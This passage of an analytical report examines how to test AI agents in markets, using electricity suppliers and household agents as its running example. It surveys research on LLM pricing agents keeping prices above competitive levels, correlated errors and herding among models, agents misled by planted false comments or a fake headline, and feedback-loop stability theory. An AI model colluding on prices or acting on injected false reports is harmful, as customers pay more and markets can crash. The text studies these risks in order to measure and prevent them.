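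Language models can produce the same result without this long training. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and co-authors put language models in almost the same market and let them carry written plans from one period to the next. These agents also kept prices above the competitive level.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most standard learning programs ended up pricing near cost, although they sometimes needed millions of periods to get there. The results for language models depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. Models that saw the full price history and named one price each period kept prices high when they faced copies of themselves. Models that saw a summary and gave a set of probabilities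 for different prices every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price.

Mixed pairs could behave differently again. In one pattern, a seller set a high price and its rival learned to charge slightly less. The first seller occasionally cut its price to win customers, then raised it again. Both prices stayed above cost. A supplier therefore has to test its pricing agent with the same memory, price data and timing that it will have in use, because knowing the model and the instructions is not enough to predict how the agent will behave.

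In German local markets with two competing petrol station firms, margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). A test of one pricing agent against human-run competitors could therefore have missed the problem. The paper also notes that theory and laboratory experiments both find collusion harder to sustain with more firms, so four electricity suppliers should be less prone to it than two.

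Research on AI speculators by Dou, Goldstein and colleagues raises a similar concern about financial markets. Speculators that coordinate could profit at other investors' expense while the average price looks normal, so a test of trading agents should include simulated investors and measure what those investors lose.

### Telling coordination from ordinary high prices

A high electricity tariff may simply reflect high wholesale costs. A tester can take account of this with the index

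(observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price),

where the monopoly price is the one that would earn the sellers most together. If the competitive tariff is $1,000 a year, the monopoly tariff $1,400 and the observed tariff $1,240, the index is 0.6. In a simulation the tester sets costs and demand and can calculate both benchmarks. In a real market it has to estimate them, and the index is only as good as the estimates.

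An index above zero shows that prices are high, but not why. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) examined the cause in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* by repeating the experiment of Calvano and co-authors with 1,024 pairs of programs. The average index was about 0.67. They then switched learning off and forced one program in each pair to undercut the other. The rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 98% of pairs, as in the original experiment.

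But when they forced a program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs. A firm that wanted to protect a high price would have little reason to punish an increase. When they paired each program with one from another training run, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. The programs had learned behavior that kept prices high only with the partner they had trained with.

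They also calculated the most profitable strategy against each frozen rival. Undercutting the rival for a single period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best strategy raised profit by 17.5% on average. In all but one of the 1,024 pairs, at least one program could have earned more by changing its behaviour. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that prices stayed high because the programs never tried these alternatives, not because retaliation made them unprofitable.

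*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) found more support for punishment with a different learning method. In 36% of simulations, the expected retaliation made a single-period deviation unprofitable, and in the others the possible gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent. This may reflect a real difference between the methods, but a single-period test missed most of the profitable strategies in the other study, so the 36% might fall if someone tested Frick's programs with a search over longer deviations.

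Together these tests distinguish three explanations for a high price:

| Test | High costs | A habit of one pair | Effective retaliation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index | Near zero | Above zero | Above zero |
| Replace the rival with a stranger | Little change | Price falls | Price may stay high |
| Find the best possible deviation | No gain | Gain | No gain |

Customers pay the same in the last two cases, but the remedies differ. Replacing one supplier's pricing agent could break a habit, at least for a time. In the original experiment, programs that were given new partners and allowed to learn lost most of their extra profit, then recovered part of it over tens of thousands of periods. Twenty thousand periods take more than two years at one price change an hour, but less than six hours at one a second.

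### When test counterparts differ from real ones

The main objection to all these tests is that the counterparts may not resemble those the agent will meet once deployed. The supplier can pay for access to the model behind a popular household agent, but it can't see that agent's instructions, memory or tools. In the pricing experiments, changing such details was enough to turn high prices into competitive ones. The mix of agents also changes, so even an accurate set of counterparts soon goes out of date.

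Organisations could test their real agents together in a copy of the market where no money changes hands. The four suppliers would bring their sales agents, and developers would bring the most popular household agents. Nobody would need to reveal how an agent works. The open-source Magentic Marketplace already allows this in principle, because an agent only needs to register, look up the available actions and carry them out. Joint testing would also make it easier to study large groups of agents, where Bansal and colleagues expect problems that tests of individual agents miss.

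Testing four sales agents against six household agents involves 24 pairs, or about 18,500 conversations at 770 a pair. If every developer released a new version each month and tested it separately, they would run 48 pairs a month, or about 37,000 conversations. The computing costs might be manageable, but the commercial and legal risks could be a bigger problem. A household agent's developer could use the sessions to learn how far each supplier will cut its price. Suppliers' pricing agents could learn to coordinate with one another during the test, and a competition authority might treat the sessions as an exchange of price information.

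The market's operator could reduce these risks by running the tests itself, switching learning off and giving each company only its own results. But with learning off, the test can't measure how agents adapt. The operator could run separate sessions with learning on and then delete everything the agents learned in them, but this would take more time and require every company to trust the operator.

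A supplier that can't arrange joint tests could let its new agent handle 1% of real conversations and check whether its simulated results were close to the results with real counterparts. But mistakes would affect real customers, and few developers of household agents would change their tactics in response to an agent that theirs met in one conversation out of a hundred. For the sales agent that gives a discount after two objections, such a trial would probably show the fall from $94 to $70 but not the later fall to $40.

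## Measuring how alike agents act

Testing an agent against one counterpart at a time does not show how many other agents would do the same thing on the same day. Agents can act alike because they watch and copy one another, or because of a common cause, such as the same model, data or instructions. An operator can look for a common cause by questioning agents separately, so that no agent sees another's answer. To detect copying, the operator has to change what agents can see of one another and check whether their actions change too.

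Copying and common causes also need different remedies. If a comparison site stopped showing how many households had switched to each electricity supplier, agents could no longer choose a supplier because it was popular, but agents running the same model could still make the same mistakes.

### Removing what the facts explain

The operator of the electricity market could write a few hundred imaginary offers and present them all to a sample of household agents. Competent agents would agree on most of them because a large saving is a good reason to switch, so that agreement is not evidence of a shared bias. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimate how each agent responds to the facts, subtract that response and correlate what is left to get the residual correlation.

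This table shows three agents' chances of accepting each of four offers, using invented numbers. Two of the offers come with a rumour that the new supplier is short of money.

| Offer | Expected from the saving | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Saves $50, no rumour | 30% | 40% | 35% | 20% |
| Saves $50, rumour | 30% | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| Saves $150, no rumour | 70% | 80% | 85% | 80% |
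| Saves $150, rumour | 70% | 60% | 55% | 60% |

Agent A's residuals, in percentage points, are +10, −10, +10 and −10. Agent B's are +5, −5, +15 and −15, and Agent C's are −10, +10, +10 and −10. The raw correlation is 0.98 between A and B and 0.80 between A and C, so all three look alike. The residual correlation is 0.89 between A and B but zero between A and C, which have little in common except a preference for saving money. A false rumour would put off both A and B.

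The result depends on what the operator counts as a fact. If the operator treats the rumour as a fact, Agent A's residuals disappear. The shape of the fitted line also matters. A straight line fitted to a curved response leaves the same pattern of residuals in every agent, which can look like a shared bias. The operator should therefore publish the list of facts it removed, and fit the line on one set of offers and calculate the residuals on another.

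The right answer also has to vary from case to case. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) recorded daily advice from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks. When all three models gave advice on a stock, they all said to buy about 97% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96. But three advisers who always said "buy" would be wrong on the same days even if they had nothing else in common. The study also left out advice to hold, which hides some of the disagreement.

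A population of agents can have a low residual correlation and still be unsafe. If 600,000 household agents all correctly pick the cheapest tariff, they have no residuals, but they still leave the other three suppliers within the hour. The operator needs the raw correlation to estimate how many customers could switch at once, and the residual correlation to estimate how far their agents could be wrong together.

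### The effective number of agents

Suppose there are *N* agents, each with a residual variance of *s*², and the average correlation between two of them is *r*. The variance of their average residual is the sum of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, divided by *N*²:

[*N* *s*² + *N*(*N* − 1) *r* *s*²] / *N*² = (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* + *r* *s*².

The term (1 − *r*)*s*²/*N* shrinks as more agents join, because their individual quirks cancel. The term *r* *s*² stays the same however many there are. If the agents were independent, *n* of them would have an average with variance *s*²/*n*. Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of agents,

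*n* = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*),

which can never exceed 1/*r* when *r* is positive.

| Actual agents | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.10 | *r* = 0.48 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| 600,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.1 |

With a correlation of 0.48, which is about what Ross and colleagues found, no population is worth much more than two independent agents.

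Even small correlations matter in a large market. Suppose that, once the operator has accounted for the tariffs, each of the 600,000 household agents has a 10% chance of switching on a given day, so that 60,000 switch on average. If the agents switch independently, the number typically varies by about 230 from day to day. With a correlation of 0.01 it varies by 18,000, and with 0.48 by 125,000. A supplier could easily cope with 230 unexpected customers, but perhaps not with 18,000.

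Two agents and a few dozen cases are not enough to tell a correlation of 0.01 from zero. A sample of 1,000 agents would be enough, because a correlation of 0.01 would make the variance of their average answer eleven times what it would be if they answered independently.

### Capability and correlation in a simulated market

Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 descriptions of a market. The descriptions differed in recent price movements, volatility, analysts' opinions and the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The researchers averaged each model's five answers to each description, removed the part that the gap explained, and correlated the remainder for each of the 21 pairs of models.

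Pairs of more capable models had higher residual correlations. This held whether the researchers measured capability by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, or by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. Whether two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference. The variance of one model's residuals was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not bring the variance below 0.010. The 0.48 is the ratio of the second figure to the first.

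The link with capability is less certain than its reported significance suggests (*p* = 0.001 or lower). Each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model can shift six points. Tieman and Markou (2026) had the same problem with 703 pairs from 38 models in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, so they resampled models instead of pairs. With seven models, that method would probably give a very wide range of estimates. Ross and colleagues could also shuffle the capability scores among the models many times and count how often the shuffled scores produce an equally strong link.

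The finding about companies is even weaker. The study's appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies. If the seven models came from that list, only three of the 21 pairs shared a company, which is too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

The correlation of 0.48 may be too high for agents that act on a single answer. Averaging five answers removes much of the random variation within each model, which raises the correlation between models. If half the variance of a single answer were random, a correlation of 0.48 between averages would correspond to about 0.29 between single answers, and the limit would be 3.5 independent agents instead of 2.1. The residuals also still contain the models' responses to volatility and analysts' opinions, and some of those responses may have been sensible.

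Ross and colleagues then put copies of one model into a simulated market for a single asset, alongside traders that bought and sold at random. Over 100 rounds, the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90, and the agents received a noisy estimate of it. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as agents replaced more of the random traders. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which traded most aggressively on the gap between the price and the estimated value, left the smallest error, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious, left the largest. The agents' similarity did no harm here because the judgement they shared was correct.

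In another test, every agent read eight comments each round, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. When agents did all the trading, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were mixed.

This is good evidence that one false source can mislead a whole market of agents. It is weaker evidence about correlation, because each agent would also have been misled on its own. A better comparison would give different agents different false comments, some too high and some too low, so that each was equally misled but their errors could cancel. The market was also very simple, with one asset and a fixed rule for moving the price, and no agent could profit by learning that the comments were false. Each condition was run only three times.

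### Shared errors across models

Larger studies also find that models make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one of two sets of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, which supports Ross and colleagues' finding on capability. But models from the same company also agreed more, by about two to seven percentage points across the two sets.

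Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models, so comparing models' shared errors with random choice overstates how much of the similarity is peculiar to AI. Tieman and Markou account for this by comparing how often each pair of models agreed on wrong answers with how often the other models chose those same answers.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to copies of a small open model that bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Both 10 copies and 40 copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Across four model families, the average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models.

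They also traced part of the likeness to preference training, which teaches a model to give answers that people or other models prefer. In one family of models, the correlation rose from 0.56 before this training to 0.80 after. This could help explain why models from different companies agree, since most developers use similar training. However, the questions were about common misconceptions, on which models may be unusually likely to share errors.

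Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 real events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If both figures were right, any number of such models would be equivalent to at most 1.3 independent forecasters, and any number of people to at most 3 to 10.

However, Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two forecasters who gave every event a 50% chance would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The human range also comes from a different study. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts for the same 568 events.

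### Whether agents herd less than people

Some experiments suggest that AI agents would make markets calmer. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, a Federal Reserve paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) used AI agents to repeat an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. Participants traded an asset that would turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each participant could see the earlier trades and had a private signal that was right 70% of the time. Herding meant ignoring the signal and following the majority of earlier trades.

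In one version, participants knew that an event had changed the asset's value. The agents fully followed their signals in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. In another version, participants did not know whether an event had occurred, and the figures were 97% and 51%. The agents never herded in either version, and when they traded against their signals, they also traded against the crowd.

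The main reason was that the agents made little use of the earlier trades. In one example from Hansen and Lee's (2026) later presentation of the study, four earlier participants had bought, one had sold and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, as if nobody had traded. Taking the earlier trades into account gives 96 and 83, so it should have bought after either signal. When the researchers added guidance on making the best decision, agents herded in 47% of decisions, compared with about 6% for the professionals. A company that tuned its agents for profit might therefore bring herding back.

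The experiment tests whether agents copy each other, not whether a common cause makes them act alike, and Hansen and Lee explicitly set aside the danger that many traders will use the same model. The signals were private and could differ, so agents that followed them often acted differently. In the electricity market, the main signal is a public tariff, so following the signal, which prevented herding in the experiment, could make many agents act at once. The professionals were less consistent, which would have spread out their responses to a shared signal.

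The averages also hide large differences between models. In the version where participants knew the value had changed, Llama 3 fully followed its signals 98% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%. *Machine Spirits* (2026) likewise found a wide range of behaviour when different models traded in a laboratory market. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that agents usually kept prices close to an asset's true value and seldom produced the bubbles that people do. This result is reassuring where agents can work out the true value, but it provides little evidence about cases in which they all get it wrong.

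The right human baseline for household agents is households that choose for themselves. The operator could put the same imaginary offers to a few hundred of these households, calculate their residual correlation in the same way, and compare the spread of their actual switching dates with the spread of the agents' dates.

### When agents copy one another

Agents can copy heavily when they have little other information. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapted the Music Lab, an experiment in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw 48 song titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. In some simulated worlds, but not others, agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song. For each of 13 models, the researchers ran eight copies of each world with visible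 counts to find out whether the same songs won every time.

When agents could see the counts, their recommendations moved away from those of agents that chose independently. On average, this shift was about nine times as large as in the human experiment. When the songs were also listed in order of popularity, it was about four times as large. In that condition, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' independent appeal did, for every model. The comparison with humans is rough because people listened to real songs and could choose as many as they liked.

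More capable models copied less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were ordered by popularity. Ross and colleagues found the opposite trend for residual correlation, which rose with capability. If both trends hold, a household that upgrades its agent will get one less likely to follow the crowd but more likely to make the same mistakes as other good agents. The operator would have to measure both, since an improvement in one could hide that the other had got worse.

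The results may differ from those of the Federal Reserve experiment because the tasks differ. Traders in that experiment knew how reliable their signal was and could do a simple calculation, whereas song lyrics have no correct answer. Household agents have clear numbers when they compare prices but not when they judge whether a supplier is trustworthy, so they may be more likely to copy other agents' judgments of suppliers than their price comparisons.

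*Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate copying from common causes outside a simulation. In the study, 200 agents from four model families each started with $100,000 in pretend money and traded at live American share prices for seven days. Some groups of ten worked in isolation, and others could read one another's messages or notes.

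In two model families, agents that communicated held far more of the same shares. In the DeepSeek groups, two accounts had on average 14% of their holdings in common when isolated and 30–40% when they could communicate, excluding a fund that tracks the whole market. But every agent running Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chip maker TSMC, whether it could communicate or not, and five isolated ones bought at the same price in the same second. Without the isolated group for comparison, an observer might have attributed these shared purchases to copying.

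The researchers also used the order in which agents started work each morning. Agents that started within a minute of each other could not see each other's new posts, but those that started later could. Seeing a post made an agent about seven percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of at least eight words from it. The effect on that morning's trades was 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Similar wording is therefore a poor indicator of similar trading, at least over a few hours.

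Over several days, agents adopted one another's rules for selling. On one message board, all ten Opus agents set automatic sale prices for TSMC between $438 and $442, eight of them at exactly $440. Across the groups that could communicate, 40–91% of sales came within half an hour of another member's sale of the same share, compared with 14–53% in isolated groups. These rules resemble the shared exit rules that may have hurt the hedge funds in August 2007, but the agents developed some of theirs within a week.

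Agents sometimes adopted the same rule without copying it. In another group, all ten Opus agents adopted the same warning level for a measure of credit risk, and three said they had taken it from the message board. But in a separate group, nine of ten agents chose that level although nobody there had posted it. An agent's own explanation for its choice is therefore not enough to establish copying. The study also had only one group for each combination of model and type of communication, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

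The electricity operator could measure copying more cleanly by choosing at random which agents see how many households have switched. If agents that see the numbers follow the crowd more than those that don't, the difference measures copying. Any similarity among agents that can't see the numbers comes from common causes.

A small group of determined agents can sometimes change what all the others do. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations in which agents met in pairs and succeeded if both chose the same word. They calculated how many agents would have to insist on a different word to change the one everyone had settled on. In one population, 3% of agents were enough to change the word, but changing it back took more than 63%. An earlier experiment with people had put the threshold at 25%. A group could sometimes avoid a high threshold by first moving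 the population to a third word.

How well agents resist one rival convention is therefore a poor guide to how well they will resist others. But the agents in this game gained only by agreeing. Households gain nothing by choosing the same supplier, so tipping is a more likely danger where agents need a common standard, such as which comparison site to trust.

### What several developers' models buy

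Using models from several developers makes agents act less alike, but the reduction is smaller than the number of developers would lead one to expect. Suppose household agents are split equally among several model families, and Begin and colleagues' correlations of 0.68 within a family and 0.40 between families also hold for decisions to switch. The 600,000 agents in the earlier example would then behave as follows.

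| Model families | Average correlation | Effective number of agents | Typical daily variation in switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.68 | 1.5 | 148,000 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 1.9 | 132,000 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 123,000 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 2.3 | 118,000 |

Going from one family to four reduces the variation by 17%, and adding six more reduces it by only another 4%. Even with an unlimited number of families, the agents would be equivalent to only 2.5 independent ones.

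Whether two models come from different companies is also a poor guide to how different they are. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a Qwen model made the most similar errors of any two different models, more similar even than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. Tieman and Markou chose models by measuring differences in how they wrote answers to unrelated questions. Groups of five models chosen this way gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than other equally capable groups.

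Evidence from software is similar. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites two studies. In one, a majority vote among three agent-written programs cut average failures from about 387 to 131. In the other, combining models brought less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent.

Giving agents different instructions can reduce the correlation between them nearly as much as using different models. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model distinct roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Households' real preferences could have a similar effect if agents asked about them. One household might want a fixed price and another renewable power, which would give their agents good reasons to act differently.

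Making agents differ for its own sake would be a mistake. If a supplier publishes a misleading tariff, every agent should ideally recognise it, and a mixture that includes weaker models would leave some households paying more. Likeness helps when agents share a correct judgement and the market can absorb what they do, but it is harmful when the judgement is wrong or when too many agents make the same choice for it to remain a good one. Better models don't help with the latter problem, because each agent is already choosing well on the facts it has.

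Mixing models also does little against a false report that all the agents read. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, showed a fake headline to models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and all three sold everything they held. When 400 agents that decided this way traded in a simulated market, the headline caused a crash in every run. The electricity operator should repeat its test with one false tariff or rumour inserted into the agents' sources. If agents from all the developers then switch together, separate sources of price data would probably help more than adding another model.

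## Estimating whether agents' reactions to one another settle or grow

When many agents make the same mistake, the damage depends partly on how they react to one another afterwards. Their reactions die out if the gain of the feedback loop is below one, and grow until somebody steps in if it is above one. The gain is hard to work out for the volume loop of 2010, which involved thousands of traders, but much easier for a loop between two booksellers.

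### Two booksellers' programs

In 2011 a biology lab looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. It found 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones, starting at $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, followed the prices of the two new copies and worked out the rule behind each. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook, presumably to be slightly cheaper. A few hours later bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and would have bought profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin.

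One pass round the loop multiplies both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268,

so they rose by about 27% a day and doubled every three days. On the second day bordeebook was asking $3.54 million. Eight more passes took it to the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), profnath then noticed. Its price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. If both programs had kept their old rules, the price would have been back at $23.7 million in 51 days.

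Neither rule looks dangerous alone, since many shops undercut a rival by a fraction of a percent and many resellers add 27%. But with profnath's rule unchanged, any markup by bordeebook above 0.17% would have pushed the gain above one.

A gain below one would not have fixed the rules either. Neither program took account of what the book was worth, so both prices would have shrunk towards zero. If bordeebook had averaged the price from its old rule with a fixed $40, the gain would have been 0.63 and its price would have settled near $55. The fixed reference lowers the gain and gives the price a sensible level to settle at.

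These programs never learned anything. The same calculation works for agents that do learn, with each agent's policy in place of its price.

### One model that changes its own data

An agent that retrains on the results of its own behaviour is in a loop with itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when such a loop settles. In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model parameters θ with the lowest average loss on data from a fixed distribution *D*. In performative prediction the distribution depends on the deployed model, so it becomes *D*(θ), and the developer cares about the performative risk

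PR(θ) = E<sub>*z*∼*D*(θ)</sub>[ℓ(*z*; θ)],

the average loss ℓ of model θ on the cases *z* that arise once θ is in use.

A model is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data that the stable model produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk, which is measured for each model on the data that it produces itself. Retraining can find a stable model, because each round picks the best model for the data from the previous round, but it cannot search for an optimal one.

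An example from Perdomo and colleagues, slightly adapted to the electricity market, shows the difference. A comparison site predicts which households will switch supplier, and suppliers use the predictions to decide who gets offers. Without the predictions, 70% of households with high bills and 30% of those with low bills would switch. For each percentage point a prediction is above 50%, extra offers raise the actual switching rate by 0.2 points. Each point below 50% lowers the rate by the same amount.

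The site's first model predicts that 70% of high-bill households will switch, and 74% do. The retrained model predicts 74%, and 74.8% switch. The next predicts 74.8%, and 74.96% switch. Each change is a fifth of the one before, so the gain is 0.2, and the predictions settle at 75%, where they match the share that switches.

But the model with the lowest performative risk predicts 83.3%, and about 76.7% of households then switch. It overstates the rate, yet its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because its prediction makes the households' behaviour less uncertain. In general, if the households' natural switching rate is μ away from 50% and ε is the strength of their reaction, the stable prediction is μ/(1 − ε) away from 50% and the optimal one is μ/(1 − 2ε) away. A survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguishes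 learning, which fits a model to people as they are, from steering, which moves people to where the model predicts well. The optimal model here does some of both, and the households may not want to be steered.

Perdomo and colleagues' general condition uses three quantities. The sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit. The smoothness, β, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data move by one unit. The curvature, γ, is the least rate at which that slope changes as the model changes, so a high γ means that the best model is hard to dislodge. Retraining converges if

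ε < γ/β,

and after *k* rounds the distance to the stable model is at most (εβ/γ)<sup>*k*</sup> times what it was at the start. The ratio εβ/γ is therefore an upper limit on the gain.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the three assumptions fails. Large neural networks generally fail the curvature assumption, so deployers of language models can use the theorem to identify what affects convergence, but usually not to guarantee it. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, which won't hold when counterparts remember earlier rounds.

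Checking for stability is fairly easy. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner suggest collecting data under current conditions, training a new model on them and seeing whether it beats the deployed one. A deployer that retrains regularly can also compare the sizes of successive changes to the model. In the example, they shrank from 4 to 0.8 to 0.16 percentage points. Changes that grow each time are a warning sign of instability, unless something outside the market explains them. Checking for optimality is much harder, because the deployer generally can't tell from today's data how any other model would do once people had reacted to it.

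Deployers can also retrain on old data along with the newest. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that reusing data from earlier deployments makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. Suppose every change in a model provokes an opposite change 1.1 times as large. Retraining on only the latest round overshoots further each time, but retraining on the last two rounds together shrinks the swings by about a quarter per round. If the reaction is 1.1 times as large in the same direction, pooling two rounds only cuts the growth from 10% to about 7% a round.

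### Several models that change one another's data

Competing agents affect the data that they and their competitors learn from. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of several mapping apps that forecast travel times. Each app's recommendations affect the traffic, and every app then learns from the traffic they all caused.

When several developers train models on data that all the models affect, two kinds of equilibrium are possible. In a performatively stable equilibrium, each model is the best one for the data that the whole set of models produces. In a Nash equilibrium, each developer also accounts for how its own model changes the data. Repeated retraining leads to a performatively stable equilibrium under conditions like those for a single model. If all the agents are equally sensitive, the limit on each one's sensitivity is the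 single-agent limit, γ/β, divided by the square root of the number of agents. With four agents, each can therefore be at most half as sensitive as one agent alone could be.

Cooperation can relax the limit. Li, Yau and Wai (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction with Greedy Deployment and Consensus Seeking Agents*, studied agents that work towards one common model, such as the regional spam filters of a single email provider. Only the average sensitivity matters in that case, so regions with low sensitivity can offset one with high sensitivity. Some systems diverge at or above the limit. The result is less likely to apply to rival electricity suppliers, which are unlikely to share a pricing model and might face objections from a competition authority if they did.

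Adding agents can also make a stable system erratic. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) models several agents that predict the same outcome and whose predictions push that outcome in the opposite direction, as when drivers avoid a road because an app forecasts a jam. After every round, each agent adjusts its model slightly, at a speed set by its learning rate. Piliouras and Yu proved that the agents converge if their learning rates are low enough. But for any fixed learning rate, the system becomes chaotic once the agents' total influence is large enough. Two nearly identical starting points can then lead to paths that repeatedly come together and separate, which makes long-range prediction infeasible.

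At the learning rate used in their simulations, 0.05, adding one agent can be enough to stop the reactions from settling. If each agent has an influence of 1 and all of them start with the same model, the gain near the stable point is 1 − 0.21(1 + *n*) for *n* agents. With eight agents the gain is −0.89, so they overshoot, but by less each time. With nine it is −1.10, and they no longer settle. The simulation with a total influence of 14 is chaotic. Halving the learning rate raises the limit from eight agents to 18. These limits assume that every new agent adds influence, but a new electricity supplier would take customers from the others, and the total might hardly change.

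### The reflexivity matrix

A single number for the whole group ignores who affects whom. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, replace it with a table that they call the reflexivity matrix, Γ, with a row and a column for each agent. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is

Γ<sub>*ij*</sub> = *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> / μ<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the most that a one-unit change in agent *j*'s policy can change the slope of agent *i*'s loss, and μ<sub>*i*</sub> is the curvature of that loss. The entry limits how far agent *j* can move agent *i*'s best policy.

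The proof that some markets settle starts at agent *i*'s best policy, where the slope of its loss is zero. If the agents change their policies by amounts *d*<sub>*j*</sub>, the slope at that policy becomes at most the sum of *a*<sub>*ij*</sub>*d*<sub>*j*</sub>. Because of the loss's curvature, agent *i*'s new best policy is then no further from the old one than the sum of Γ<sub>*ij*</sub>*d*<sub>*j*</sub>.

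Suppose two copies of a market start with different policies and retrain at the same time. If the list *d*<sub>*t*</sub> records each agent's gap between the two copies at round *t*, then *d*<sub>*t*+1</sub> ≤ Γ*d*<sub>*t*</sub>, and so *d*<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ Γ<sup>*t*</sup>*d*<sub>0</sub>.

Finally, the spectral radius ρ(Γ) is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. It is the factor by which each multiplication by Γ can stretch such a list in the long run. If it is below one, the gaps shrink to zero and all starting points lead to the same performatively stable equilibrium. For a single agent, this is Perdomo and colleagues' condition.

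The matrix can give a guarantee where Narang and colleagues' older condition can't. Suppose each of four suppliers watches only the next one in a ring and copies 80% of its changes. A $10 disturbance shrinks to about $4 after one trip around the ring, and the spectral radius is 0.8. The older condition combines the same four effects into 1.6, which is too high for a guarantee.

When the spectral radius is above one, Mahrous and Di Pietro prove much less. For any radius between one and two, they construct a market in which agents that see only their own data accumulate losses in proportion to time, whatever learning method they use. These losses last for a limited number of rounds, and they last longer the closer the radius is to one. At a radius of 1.10, the proof covers only five rounds. It also relies on very noisy data, with a standard deviation about nine times the quantity that the agents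 need to learn.

Nobody can prove that every market with a spectral radius above one will settle, because some don't. Others may, and Mahrous and Di Pietro say explicitly that they have not ruled this out. One reason is that the matrix entries are upper limits on the reactions and ignore their direction. If two suppliers each have an effect of 0.6 on their own next tariff, the first might also follow 60% of the second's changes, while the second moves by 60% of the first's changes in the opposite direction. The matrix then has a spectral radius of 1.2, but the reactions partly cancel, so the true gain is 0.85 and the tariffs settle.

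### Four suppliers' pricing agents

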